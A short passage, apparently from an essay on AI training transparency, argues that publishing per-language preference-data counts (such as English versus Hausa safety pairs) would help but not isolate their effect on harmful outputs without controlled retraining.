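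Even if developers published complete figures for their preference data, comparing released models wouldn't isolate the effect of that data. Suppose a developer disclosed that it had 200,000 safety pairs in English and 300 in Hausa, and its model gave more harmful answers in Hausa. The developer would probably also have used far less Hausa text, tested its Hausa filters less and hired fewer people to check the results, since all of these depend on how important it considers the market. Comparing the model with the developer's next one wouldn't isolate the effect either, because companies usually change the pretraining data, model size and training method at the same time.

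If developers published how many preference pairs they had in each language, how many people judged them, and how many labels came from translation or an AI judge, researchers could look for languages with similar amounts of text but very different annotator pools and better compare how models behave in them. To measure the effect of the Hausa speakers' judgments directly, a developer would still have to train the same model with and without them.
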